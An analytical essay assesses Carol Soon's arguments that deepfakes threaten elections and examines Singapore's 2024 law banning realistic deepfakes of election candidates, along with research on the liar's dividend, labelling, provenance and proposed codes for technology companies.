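# Carol Soon on deepfakes, elections and Singapore's 2024 ban on candidate deepfakes

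## Carol Soon and her case that deepfakes threaten elections

Carol Soon is a social scientist in Singapore who studies false information online and how governments and technology companies respond to it. In 2024 Singapore proposed a ban on deepfakes of election candidates. A deepfake is video, audio or an image that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Soon argued, mostly in joint work with her colleague Samantha Quek, that AI-generated content threatens elections and that the proposed ban was well targeted but not enough. Parliament passed the ban that October, and it first applied at the general election of 3 May 2025.

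Carol Soon led research on media and digital policy for more than 12 years at the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), a think-tank within the National University of Singapore (NUS). She is now Associate Professor (Practice) and deputy head of the university's communications and new media department, according to her NUS staff profile, *Carol Soon*. She is also vice chair of Singapore's Media Literacy Council and an adjunct principal scientist at the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, a government-funded body that develops tools for detecting deepfakes. These roles put her fairly close to the official effort against online falsehoods.

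Soon's views on deepfakes and elections appear mainly in three texts. *Safeguarding Elections from Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, IPS Working Paper 56 (Soon and Quek, 2024), came out in August 2024, when the government was still only considering a temporary ban. Soon and Quek's commentary in The Straits Times, which the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2024) republished, appeared on 23 September, two weeks after the Bill reached Parliament and three weeks before it passed. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025*, Working Paper 70 (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026), came out in January 2026 and reports a survey of 2,071 voters taken just after the election.

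### The argument

Soon and Quek begin with the benefits of AI in elections. Candidates use it to draft speeches, marketing emails and fund-raising texts, and to handle scheduling and budgets, which leaves staff more time for voters. Poorer parties may gain most, because cheap tools let them put out more targeted advertising than they otherwise could. Voters can translate election material into their own languages. Fact-checkers can use tools such as Intel's FakeCatcher, which looks for changes in blood flow that appear in real faces but not in synthetic ones. With these uses in mind, the pair wanted any rule on deepfakes to leave room for entertainment, education and efforts to interest people in voting.

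Soon and Quek also warn about chatbots, which make things up and may pick up political leanings from their training data and from the people who rate their answers. They cite a test from early 2024 in which five chatbots got about half their answers to voters' questions wrong. But the Bill dealt with manipulated depictions of candidates. Soon and Quek's case that these threaten elections rests on four claims: fakes cost little to make, they spread widely, they can mislead people even when nobody means harm, and they let politicians dismiss genuine footage as fake.

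The evidence that deepfakes are cheap comes from a robocall, an automated telephone message. In January 2024, a voice imitating President Joe Biden reached thousands of voters in the two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for a rival candidate, had commissioned the message, which reportedly cost US$150 to produce. One case is enough because the claim is only that almost anyone can afford a passable imitation of a head of state.

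The pair cite two clips to show how widely deepfakes can spread. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, a three-minute deepfake of Suharto, the late Indonesian president, drew more than 4.7 million views on X. The fake Suharto reminded voters how much their votes mattered, and observers thought the clip might help the Golkar party. In July 2024, a video used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to say that she, then the US vice-president, "did not know the first thing about running the country". It drew more than 128 million views, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy text.

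The Harris clip also bears on intent. Its maker posted it as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying so. The repost is most of the problem, because people who see a parody without its label may not realize it is a joke, whatever its maker intended. Kramer, too, said afterwards that he had wanted to highlight the need for AI rules, according to an Associated Press report that Soon and Quek cite, but voters who answered the phone heard the same message whatever his motive.

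Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs NUS's AI Institute, described a gentler case to Chin (2024) for *Bill to combat deepfakes during election timely despite challenges*. India's Bharatiya Janata Party made videos in which its Delhi president, Manoj Tiwari, appeared to address regional audiences in dialects he had not recorded. Kankanhalli did not think the party meant to deceive maliciously, but the videos still raised worries about misuse. He added that malicious intent is difficult to prove. A rule that depended on the maker's motives would therefore be hard to enforce, which is a practical reason, in addition to the moral one, to accept Soon and Quek's point.

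### Views are not votes

The argument needs most care in its claim about reach, because a view count does not show how many viewers could vote in the US or how many were fooled. The humor in the Harris line is broad enough that many viewers must have taken it as a joke.

Soon and Quek are inconsistent about the robocall's effect. They first say it "could have discouraged voter turnout", which is fair. In their recommendations, though, they list it among deepfakes that "sway voters and election outcome", along with fake videos of South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, and of a Turkish politician. They give no turnout figures or polling with the stronger claim.

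The Turkish item on that list has the further problem that it is poor evidence about what AI in particular adds. Days before the 2023 election, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan showed a rally a video that linked his main challenger, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, to the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. *Fact check* (Ünker and Sparrow, 2023), written for the German broadcaster DW, found that somebody had spliced together two separate videos with entirely different backgrounds and content. The result was certainly misleading, but Soon and Quek define a deepfake as content generated by machine learning, and splicing does not require it.

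Experiments give a better idea of how fake videos affect viewers. In Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), with 2,085 participants, fake videos suggested that an innocent politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, as shown by participants' attitudes, emotions and stated voting intentions. Text-only fakes did not have this effect. Crudely edited videos did as much damage as AI-made ones.

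Other work supports the same point about technique, including a WashU report titled *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler note that other kinds of misleading video, such as crude edits and genuine clips shown in a false context, are more common than deepfakes. They also warn against judging a fake only by whether people find it credible, since a video may change viewers' beliefs or their opinion of a politician even if they don't find it credible. Because older fakes work, a finding that deepfakes fool no more people than they do is not very reassuring.

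None of this shows that a deepfake changed an election result. To establish that, a researcher would need to know how many voters saw a given fake, how many of them switched or stayed at home because of it, and whether that number exceeded the winner's margin. An experiment like Dan's measures what people say they would do after a researcher shows them a video. In a real campaign, many voters never see the clip, and those who do also see rebuttals, rival advertisements and the news. On this evidence, Soon is right that a fake can lower viewers' opinion of a candidate. The stronger claim, that deepfakes have already swayed election outcomes, goes beyond what she and Quek show.

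### Disowning what is real

Soon's remaining claim is that once everybody knows convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on camera can dismiss genuine footage as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". Soon made this point to Chin on the day the Bill was tabled, with an example that also appears in Working Paper 56: during the recent Turkish election, a video showing compromising images of a candidate "was said to be a deepfake when it was in fact real".

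She did not name the candidate, but the description fits Muharrem İnce, who led a small party and quit the presidential race on 11 May 2023, three days before the vote. İnce said that an alleged sex tape then circulating was a deepfake made with footage from "an Israeli porn site", as bne IntelliNews reported in *Big election blow for Erdogan as third candidate Ince abruptly exits contest* (2023). Reporters who covered the withdrawal did not seem to know whether the tape was real. bne IntelliNews called it "purported", Meyer (2023) called it "alleged" in *Turkey's deepfake-influenced election spells trouble*, and the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) described it as "purporting to feature" İnce. One of the two sources that Soon and Quek cite for their statement, the DW fact check, is about a different clip, the spliced video of Kılıçdaroğlu.

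Her "in fact real" is therefore much too firm. Even if she were right, the case would be an odd example, because İnce gained nothing by denying the tape and left the race anyway. He also gave other reasons for leaving. Duvar English's *İnce withdraws from presidential race three days left to elections* quotes him complaining of fake receipts as well as fake images, and saying he was leaving so that the main opposition would "have no excuses" when it lost. If the tape was fake, the episode is an example of fabrication, like the robocall, and may have helped push a candidate out.

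Survey experiments offer better support for the liar's dividend, though not quite for the version Soon gives. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five of them on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. The scandals involved four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, all of whom had left office. All five experiments presented the scandals as text, and two also showed some participants the video. Most participants then read a reply that the researchers had written for the politician. One version dismissed the story as fake, arguing that nobody can tell any more what is true. Another blamed the politician's enemies for the story. In four of the experiments, a comparison group saw no reply.

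Politicians gained support by falsely calling text reports about them misinformation. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. Across all the experiments, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when the politician blamed enemies. Political psychologists would call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. Supporters of the other party also became less opposed to the politician.

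The lie mostly failed against video. In February 2021, neither reply won the politician any support from people who had watched the clip. In November 2022, just after the US midterm elections, blaming enemies raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to uncertainty again did not. These results fit poorly with Soon's example, which is a video. Chesney and Citron's idea grew out of worry about deepfakes, but calling the evidence fake worked best against a written report, which can be forged without AI.

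It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on claiming misinformation. One of the five experiments compared that claim with an apology and with a flat denial, which politicians used long before deepfakes existed. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over the denial was small enough to be chance.

But these results are from 2021 and 2022, and video has become easier to doubt since. Between the two video experiments alone, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a large liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and told them of an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Half then read an apology, and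 half read a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the first politician scored 4.39 after the false statement and 2.97 after the apology, and the second scored 4.07 and 3.01.

These numbers do not overturn the earlier ones, because they compare the lie with an apology, while the American video experiments compared it with silence. An apology admits the offence, so almost any denial might look good by comparison. Grohmann and colleagues suggest testing the lie against silence next. The lie did make people more inclined to think the video was fake, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Most of the participants were students, and none could vote for either politician.

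Soon's point about the liar's dividend is plausible for video and well supported for text, but her Turkish case adds no evidence for it. There is also some evidence that fact-checks can counter such lies. In one of the American experiments, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain in support, although that gain was already borderline, at 0.08 standard deviations. Dan also found that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the harm that fake scandal videos did to an innocent politician.

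## What Singapore's 2024 law bans, and why Soon called it "surgical"

The law that Soon was judging is the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, or ELIONA. It adds one offence to each of Singapore's two election Acts, one of which governs parliamentary elections and the other presidential elections. Parliament passed it unanimously on 15 October 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2025.

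### The offence

Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) makes it an offence to publish certain content in Singapore during the election period. That period runs from the issue of the Writ of Election, which formally calls the poll, to the close of polling. All of these conditions must hold:

- The content is or includes online election advertising, and the publisher knows this or ought to know it.
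- It contains sound, images or video of a candidate saying or doing something.
- The candidate did not in fact say or do that thing.
- The depiction is realistic enough that some members of the public would be likely, and reasonable, to believe it.
- The depiction uses content that someone generated or manipulated by digital means.

The Law Revision Commission's *Parliamentary Elections Act 1954* (1954) defines "advertising" broadly, as any material that one could reasonably regard as intended to help a party or candidate, or to hurt a rival. Material counts even if it also has another purpose and names nobody. The definition does not mention payment, so a voter's own Facebook post can qualify.

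The last condition covers AI, Photoshop, dubbing and splicing, according to *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024), the announcement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The Bill's illustrations show how small an edit can be. In one, a candidate who said "I do not support tax increases" appears to say the opposite. In another, the candidate said both sentences in a clip, but the long pause between them was added. In a third, a candidate's real speech about public housing, given at a vacant plot, appears to take place at a temple. The added pause resembles a case that Kankanhalli described to Chin, in which somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, until she seemed drunk.

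Realism is the hardest condition to apply. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge, told Parliament in her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024) that a realistic fake would closely match the candidate's features and mannerisms, have few faults in lighting, movement or sound, and perhaps use a familiar setting such as a real rally site. She expected cartoons, beauty filters, unrealistic memes and posters that obviously paste a candidate in front of a landmark to stay lawful. But she set a low threshold for what counts as believable. She said many MPs would find it incredible that the prime minister was giving investment tips on social media, yet they had all met residents who fell for such scams. The law's wording is open to argument, because "some members of the general public" includes credulous people while "reasonably" seems to exclude them.

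A label does not make a realistic fake lawful. *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024) points out that viewers may miss a label and that people can remove it before sharing the content. Much the same thing happened when Elon Musk reposted the Kamala Harris parody.

The offence does not apply to private or domestic messages, election news from an authorised news agency, or anything else that regulations exempt. An authorised agency is one with a newspaper permit or a broadcasting licence. People who share a fake have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the depiction was false.

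Who counts as a candidate changes during the election period. Before nominations close, the ban protects only people who have paid their election deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names. Mothership (2024) reported that the ban does not cover anyone who is not on the published list. A party that keeps a new recruit secret until Nomination Day therefore leaves that person unprotected. Once nominations close, the ban protects every nominated candidate.

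Publishing a banned fake carries a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. The Returning Officer, who runs the election, can also issue a corrective direction, which is an order to remove the content, block access to it in Singapore or limit its spread. The order can go to a candidate, a party, another person connected with the offence, a social media service or an internet provider. A social media service that ignores an order without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million. For everyone else, including internet providers, the maximum fine is S$1,000, though individuals can also be jailed.

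### Who knows what a candidate said

Singapore already had a law against online falsehoods, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA). It lets a minister order a correction or a removal when content contains a false statement of fact and acting against it is in the public interest. During elections, appointed officials take over this power from ministers. POFMA works well enough when the government has the facts, as it does about its own spending, but it is harder to use on a recording of a candidate at a private dinner. Teo told Parliament that the government "is unlikely to have all the evidence" of what a candidate said or did, especially in a private setting. Vulcan Post carried the same explanation, that the person shown has to "come forward and say that this is a misrepresentation".

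ELIONA therefore relies mainly on candidates to report fakes. A candidate who finds one asks the Returning Officer to review it and declares, on an online form, that the depiction is false. Officials then test the content with detection tools such as AlchemiX, which compares a suspect recording with the speaker's actual voice. If the Returning Officer judges the complaint genuine, the officer issues a corrective direction, which Teo expected recipients to comply with within hours. The Returning Officer can act without a declaration, but Teo described this as exceptional, for instance when the facts are widely known. Anyone who thinks an order is wrong can send the Returning Officer evidence and then apply to the courts, though in a short campaign a court may well rule only after the vote.

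A dishonest candidate could try to abuse this procedure by declaring a genuine but embarrassing video fake to have it removed. The technical test is one safeguard. The other is election law, which makes a knowingly false declaration an "illegal practice" punishable by a fine of up to S$2,000, a bar on being elected and the possible loss of a seat already won.

That penalty addresses only part of the liar's dividend, because it applies to what a candidate tells the Returning Officer. A candidate who tells reporters that a genuine clip is a deepfake, but never files a request, commits no offence under ELIONA. But rivals could then ask why the candidate hadn't filed one, since an honest candidate would usually have little reason not to file.

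### How narrow the law is

On the day the government introduced the Bill, Soon told Chin that it was "surgical" because it was focused in both its offence and its time frame. Two weeks later, she and Quek used the word again in the commentary republished by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, because the Bill was specific about what manipulation it prohibited, when the ban applied and whom it protected. Teo, the minister, cited Soon on the same three points in Parliament but used the word "calibrated" instead.

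Soon was plainly right about "when". Baker McKenzie's *Ban on the publication, boosting, sharing and reposting of deepfake content* (2025) records that the Writ was issued on 15 April 2025 and polling was on 3 May, so the ban lasted 18 days. South Korea's ban starts 90 days before a vote. It forbids people to make, edit, distribute, screen or post campaign deepfakes that are hard to tell from reality. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, nearly S$50,000.

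Singapore was discussing a temporary ban by July 2024, as Chia (2024) reported in *Temporary deepfake ban discussed as way to tackle AI falsehoods*. A ban can start 90 days before an election only if the date is known by then, but Singapore's government reveals the date only when the Writ is issued, which is too late. Teo gave this as the practical obstacle when two MPs asked for a longer ban.

Her argument rules out a ban that starts a set number of days before an election, but not a year-round ban, which would not depend on the election date. For the rest of the year she preferred a code of practice for social media services, which could give them more time to respond. That choice is reasonable, but the timing of elections does not require it.

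The ban is also narrow in whom it protects, covering only candidates. Some MPs wanted it to cover fakes of influencers and entertainers endorsing a candidate. Teo replied that nobody could say how influential a person must be to qualify, or who should decide.

The Bill covers a wider range of content than "surgical" suggests. In August, Soon and Quek had wanted the rules to limit deepfakes to content made with machine learning and to take account of purpose and intent, "as interpreted by reasonable minds". The Bill covers any digital manipulation. Whether it applies depends partly on whether one could reasonably regard the material as intended to influence an election, which is close to part of their advice, but not on whether anyone meant to deceive. It also lacks an exception like South Korea's for AI content that encourages people to vote.

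So the Bill that Soon praised in September was broader than her August advice. She and Quek mention in their commentary that it covers non-AI edits, and they don't object. The government's choice seems better, because a law limited to machine learning would have missed the crude edits that proved just as damaging in Dan's experiment. Teo added that ordinary editing software now has AI features, which makes it hard to separate AI edits from other edits. Not requiring malice also fits Soon and Quek's own point about harmless intentions.

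### Hard cases

The ban would probably not cover two of the main examples in Soon's case against deepfakes if they happened in Singapore. The fake Joe Biden was a telephone call, and ELIONA covers only material that people can reach through the internet, though it could cover a recording of the call posted on Facebook. The deepfake of Suharto showed a dead man, who cannot be a candidate. Brazil's rules, by contrast, cover fakes of dead people. A Singaporean party could apparently use a deepfake of a late leader to praise its policies without breaking this law, as long as no candidate appeared in the video. The ban could apply if the video showed a candidate shaking the leader's hand, because Teo said it prohibits realistic images of candidates meeting people they never met.

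A deepfake of Halimah Yacob, Singapore's president from 2017 to 2023, tested the same limit within hours of the Writ. On 15 April 2025 she reported the clip, which copied her voice and falsely showed her making negative remarks about the government. She called it "scary how AI is being used to influence voters" (Malay Mail, 2025). ELIONA did not protect her because she was not standing for election, though a deepfake of a former president attacking the government might well influence more voters than one of a little-known candidate. When the authorities warned the public soon afterwards, they pointed to POFMA, the Miscellaneous Offences Act and the Parliamentary Elections Act. These laws offered other ways to pursue whoever spread such a clip, but not the quick route that ELIONA gives a candidate.

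The Bill has no separate exception for satire. An AI picture of a candidate campaigning on Mars in a spacesuit should still be allowed, because nobody would reasonably believe it. A photorealistic image of the same candidate dressed as a chicken at a neighbourhood fair is harder to judge, because politicians do sometimes dress up for such events. Some of the public might believe it, and a caption calling it a joke would not necessarily make it legal. To be banned, the image would also have to count as election advertising, and whether a joke is an attempt to hurt a candidate is often a matter of opinion.

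A flattering fake that the candidate approved is easier to classify but harder to police. It is banned despite the approval. Teo said that an AI video of a candidate reading a manually written speech would be unlawful, and Elections Department Singapore's *Modes of Campaigning* tells parties and candidates not to publish realistic fakes of this kind. Enforcement is harder because the procedure relies on a complaint from the person shown, who in this case is pleased with the video. Other people can ask for a review, but the Returning Officer will still ask the candidate for a declaration, and will need other objective evidence if the candidate doesn't provide one.

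Translation is a less certain example. If AI dubs a candidate's real speech into Tamil, the candidate did express those views but never spoke those words. The Bill treats a real speech as false if it is shown in a different place, so a convincing dub is probably unlawful too. That would rule out a fairly harmless way to reach voters in their own language, although subtitles would still be allowed.

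Whether a message counts as private depends on several factors, including how many people in Singapore can see it, what restricts access to it and how the members know one another. Having to log in or pay does not count as a restriction. A family chat is private, and a huge Telegram group that anyone can join is not. A closed WhatsApp group for, say, the 400 households of a housing block falls between them if an administrator approves each member but most are strangers to one another. The Act sets no number at which such a group stops being private.

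A clip posted the day before the Writ is first published outside the election period. But under the Law Revision Commission's text of the Act, content counts as published again on any day when someone takes a step to amplify access to it in Singapore. Anyone who shares or boosts the clip after the Writ can therefore commit the offence, provided the person shown already counts as a candidate. It is unclear what happens if the clip simply stays online and people keep finding it, or whether a platform's automatic recommendations count as a "step" to amplify it. These questions matter because fakes posted just before the Writ could still be circulating when voting begins.

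### The objections

He Ting Ru, an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, supported the Bill but questioned its exemptions. In her speech, *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill* (2024), she argued that news organisations can report on a fake without reproducing it, and that a debunked clip on a news site could still spread as real because many readers look only at headlines and pictures. She also disliked giving licensed outlets a freedom that others lack.

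Teo replied that news agencies have a duty to report fairly and accurately, and that they already show images of scams to warn the public. She added that He's own proposal to educate voters with short videos would probably require showing some fakes too. Her reply answers the worry about spreading a fake well, but it doesn't answer the complaint about unequal treatment. An independent fact-checker without a licence cannot rely on the news exemption, and would have to argue that an article exposing a fake is not election advertising.

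He also feared that the exemption for private messages would become a "trojan horse". Her example was Slovakia's 2023 election, when a fake recording of the politician Michal Šimečka discussing electoral fraud spread on Telegram channels two days before the vote. Teo answered that large, open groups are not private, and that the authorities can act against the same clip wherever it appears publicly. On that reading, the law would cover the Slovak channels if they were open to all, but not a fake passed between hundreds of small family chats. Covering those chats would mean policing what relatives send one another, so I don't think the gap is a serious flaw.

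On foreign interference, He asked how penalties in Singapore could deter people beyond its reach. Teo said that the ban applies whatever the publisher's nationality, that other rules already forbid foreigners to publish election advertising, and that a separate law covers foreign interference. These rules don't bring a foreign troll farm before a Singaporean court, so the useful power in practice is ordering a platform or internet provider to block the content. On fines, He doubted that S$1 million would matter to companies worth trillions. Teo replied that the sum matched penalties in similar Singaporean laws and that a company would also suffer damage to its reputation.

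Critics outside Parliament were more worried about state power. While the ban was still under discussion, Kirsten Han, an activist who had received two POFMA orders, argued that the government should not respond to every problem by giving itself more laws and discretion. She preferred open debate and teaching people to judge sources for themselves.

Lasse Schuldt objected in Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024) that the new bans in Singapore and South Korea don't require prosecutors to show likely harm. Earlier laws against false news in the region generally required proof that a falsehood was likely to harm some public interest. Schuldt expected the change to chill free speech and make governments "arbiters of truth". He also noted that Singapore's Bill makes suspects prove they had no reason to think a depiction was false.

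Schuldt overstates the ban's breadth when he writes that every election-related deepfake becomes a crime. The deepfake of Halimah was plainly election-related, but ELIONA did not cover it. He is right, though, that the ban does not depend on harm. The Bill gives the example of an added pause. Such an edit might change nobody's opinion, but publishing it could still lead to prison.

Teo's speeches partly answer this. Šimečka's party lost after leading in the polls, and Teo admitted that nobody could say for certain whether the recording had contributed. She concluded that Singapore should not take such a risk at all. This is a persuasive reason to remove a fake quickly, because proof of harm would come only after the vote. It is a much weaker reason to jail the person who posted it, because a criminal court sits after the election and has time to consider whether the fake was likely to mislead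 anyone about something that mattered.

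## Labels and duties for technology companies

ELIONA does not cover most of what AI can add to a campaign, such as an invented crowd or a deepfake of someone who is not a candidate. Soon and Quek also wanted voters to know when election material is artificial, and technology companies to have year-round duties under a code of practice.

The disclosure proposal dates from Working Paper 56. Singapore's election Acts already require election advertisements to identify who authorised them and who paid, and Soon and Quek wanted to extend these requirements to AI-generated and AI-manipulated material. ELIONA bans realistic fakes of candidates even if they are labelled. Labels would matter for material that stays lawful, including deepfakes of dead leaders and AI-enhanced backgrounds, which Teo told Parliament were not inherently wrong.

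### The code they proposed

The government had announced a code when it introduced the Bill, and the commentary republished by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy set out what the code should require. Companies would have to ensure that synthetic media was declared as such, and they would owe users a duty of care. They would also have to put resources into teaching the public how people use synthetic media to deceive, and work with researchers on evidence-based solutions.

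The duty of care is the least detailed of these measures. Such a duty usually means taking reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, but the commentary doesn't specify which steps would be enough or what would happen to a company that failed to take them. A regulator could interpret it as requiring anything from a help page to round-the-clock monitoring.

The education part is clearer, and some companies already did a little of it. In 2024 Google ran a "prebunking" campaign in parts of the EU, which taught people common manipulation tricks before they met them. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a US$2 million fund for AI literacy, a small sum for either company. In Singapore the state does much of this work. When the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked about political deepfakes in May 2026, MDDI (2026) pointed to a government digital skills programme and workshops on generative AI for seniors. Soon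 and Quek's proposal would shift some of the cost to the companies that host the fakes.

A company could meet the research duty cheaply by paying for a study or two, but giving outsiders data on who saw each fake would be much more useful. In 2024, Meta offered some access to its data through its Content Library, which lets researchers search public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Working Paper 56 also suggests that each social media app include an election centre with official information that the company keeps up to date. TikTok had built these for voters in the UK, the US, South Africa and the EU. For Singapore's 2023 presidential election, it provided only content labels and search guides that directed users to the Elections Department.

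The other suggestion is that chatbots should send people with election questions to the department's website, much as ChatGPT sent American voters to CanIVote.org. This is sensible for questions about where and how to vote, since a wrong answer could make somebody lose their vote, but it does little for a voter who wants to know how two parties differ on housing. For news, Soon and Quek suggested that chatbots promote trustworthy sources such as Singapore's licensed news sites. Licensed outlets already have an exemption in ELIONA that He Ting Ru disliked, and this would give them a second advantage over unlicensed ones.

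### The rules they drew on

Brazil's electoral court approved rules in 2024 that require campaigns to label AI-generated and AI-manipulated content. They also ban deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown agreed, so labelling a deepfake doesn't make it legal there either. Candidates who break the ban can lose their registration, or their seat if elected. Technology companies must promptly remove content that poses a risk.

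By contrast, Arizona's law, also from 2024, allows deepfakes that are labelled. It forbids people to create, sponsor or distribute deceptive deepfakes in the 90 days before an election unless they clearly disclose the use of AI.

The British rule is a weaker precedent than Working Paper 56 suggests. The UK requires digital campaign material to carry an imprint with its creator's name and address. The imprint shows voters who is behind an advertisement but not whether it was made with AI, so a compliant advertisement can still contain an undisclosed deepfake. Soon and Quek wanted Singapore to add something closer to Brazil's label.

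American courts have since made such laws harder to defend. Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris parody, challenged two Californian laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The first allowed election parodies only with a label. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of it, partly because the label would have filled the screen of a video like Kohls's. The second required large platforms to block deceptive deepfakes of candidates, and Teo had cited it to Parliament as an example of what other governments were doing. Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025, finding that the second conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. These rulings don't bind courts in Arizona, but a challenger there could make the same free-speech argument against compulsory labels.

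In February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed the voluntary Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. Its seven goals range from preventing deceptive content to educating the public. The wording gives signatories considerable discretion. For example, they attach information about a file's origin only "where appropriate and technically feasible". Soon and Quek compared the companies' measures with the seven goals and found that only OpenAI had acted on evaluation, the promise to learn from what had worked. The accord was written for the elections of 2024, and Singapore voted in May 2025.

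*When a deepfake image becomes real harm*, a commentary in Singapore Law Watch, makes the general complaint that voluntary commitments don't necessarily create binding deadlines, common standards for removal or clear accountability. This is the best argument for a binding code, because a regulator can fine a company that breaks one, whereas a broken promise leads to some bad publicity.

### How labels and provenance records fail

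Uploaders usually have to declare that AI made their content, and the platform then shows a label with the post. TikTok requires this declaration for realistic content that is wholly AI-generated or significantly edited, but not for minor retouching or its own filters. The method fails if the uploader doesn't declare the use of AI. Teo pointed out that even accurate labels can go unnoticed or disappear when content is reposted.

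A provenance record is stored inside the file instead. The best-known kind is Content Credentials, a standard developed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard saves a file, it adds a record of the file's origin and edits. It also computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents, and puts a digital signature on the record and the hash together. A viewer's software can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If somebody has changed the picture or the record since, one of these checks will fail.

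This makes a record hard to forge, but it can easily be lost. A screenshot produces a new file with no history, and some platforms strip out the data on upload. Many AI tools never add a record, and plenty of genuine footage lacks one too, so a missing record proves very little. Meta's Stable Signature hides a watermark in the image itself, where a screenshot is less likely to remove it. Even so, malicious actors may find ways around provenance tools, according to Singapore's own framework for generative AI, which Working Paper 56 describes.

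Provenance may be better at helping honest politicians than at exposing dishonest ones. Microsoft has offered Content Credentials to politicians and election officials so that they can mark their own videos as authentic. A candidate who did this consistently could point out that a suspicious clip lacked the usual record. But a politician secretly filmed on somebody's phone could say the same about a genuine clip, which is another example of the liar's dividend.

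Neither method deals with real pictures used to mislead, because an unedited photograph needs no AI label and its provenance record would show no alteration. In 2026 the government blocked 14 online posts, mostly in Chinese, which suggested that Indians were overrunning Singapore. Hamzah (2026), in *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space*, reports that the posts relied on selected images and footage of crowds in Little India and at a religious festival.

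### Deceivers will not label

An obvious objection to a labelling rule is that people who want to deceive voters will ignore it, and TikTok's experience supports this. The fact-checking site Science Feedback found that TikTok accounts using AI-generated doctors to give health advice generally left out the label that TikTok requires. The BBC and the AI publication Riddance found dozens of accounts on Instagram and TikTok with unlabelled, sexualised AI images of black women. TikTok banned 20 accounts after the BBC flagged them, as reported in The Namibian's *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation*.

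Labelling only some fakes could make matters worse, because people who are used to seeing labels may assume that a video without one is real. Gordon Pennycook and three colleagues tested a similar idea with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). They showed 5,271 people recruited online a mix of true and false headlines. Some participants saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and others saw no warnings. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but participants who saw warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than the comparison group did. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in what participants would consider sharing.

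An AI label is a milder signal than those warnings, which marked stories that fact-checkers disputed. The label only shows how a video was made, and the content may be true. The effect could well differ in size for deepfakes, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would be strongest where honest campaigns label everything and dishonest ones label nothing.

In the second experiment, the unwanted effect disappeared when the researchers marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing mark no longer implied that a headline had passed a check. Content Credentials on genuine campaign videos might have a similar effect if enough parties used them. That possibility is a better reason to encourage provenance records than the hope that deceivers will adopt them.

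Soon and Quek partly answer the objection by arguing that labels not only flag deception but can also "sensitise the public to the capabilities of AI technologies". On this view, a voter who sees a few convincing, honestly labelled videos learns to be more careful with the next one, even if it has no label. The argument is reasonable, but they give no evidence that people learn this from labels. Greater awareness of fakes could also increase the liar's dividend.

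Awareness may not change what people watch, either. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at NUS, explained to the Singaporean news broadcaster CNA why viewers keep watching videos they half suspect are synthetic. NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* quotes the phrase "detection does not equal rejection".

### What Singapore has done since

The government's plan in 2024 was close to the first part of Soon and Quek's code. Teo told Parliament that the new code would come under POFMA and apply to most major social media services at all times. It would require them to have adequate systems for making manipulated content more transparent, "such as through labelling", which would put the burden on the platform and not only on the uploader. Teo said the companies had been receptive and the government aimed to issue the code in 2025.

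By mid-2026 ministers were much more cautious. In July the MP Rachel Ong asked whether the government was studying watermarks and provenance standards. MDDI (2026) replied that it was following their development through bodies such as C2PA and would assess whether they suited Singapore. In August another MP, Alex Yeo, asked about compulsory labels for AI content, like those in the EU's AI Act. MDDI (2026) said that it would keep monitoring the standards and "assess if they should be mandated". It listed two codes on online safety and a set of voluntary guidelines for chatbots, but did not mention the POFMA code that Teo had promised. The omission suggests that no labelling code was in force. On this evidence, the central part of Soon and Quek's proposal was still undecided nearly two years after they made it.

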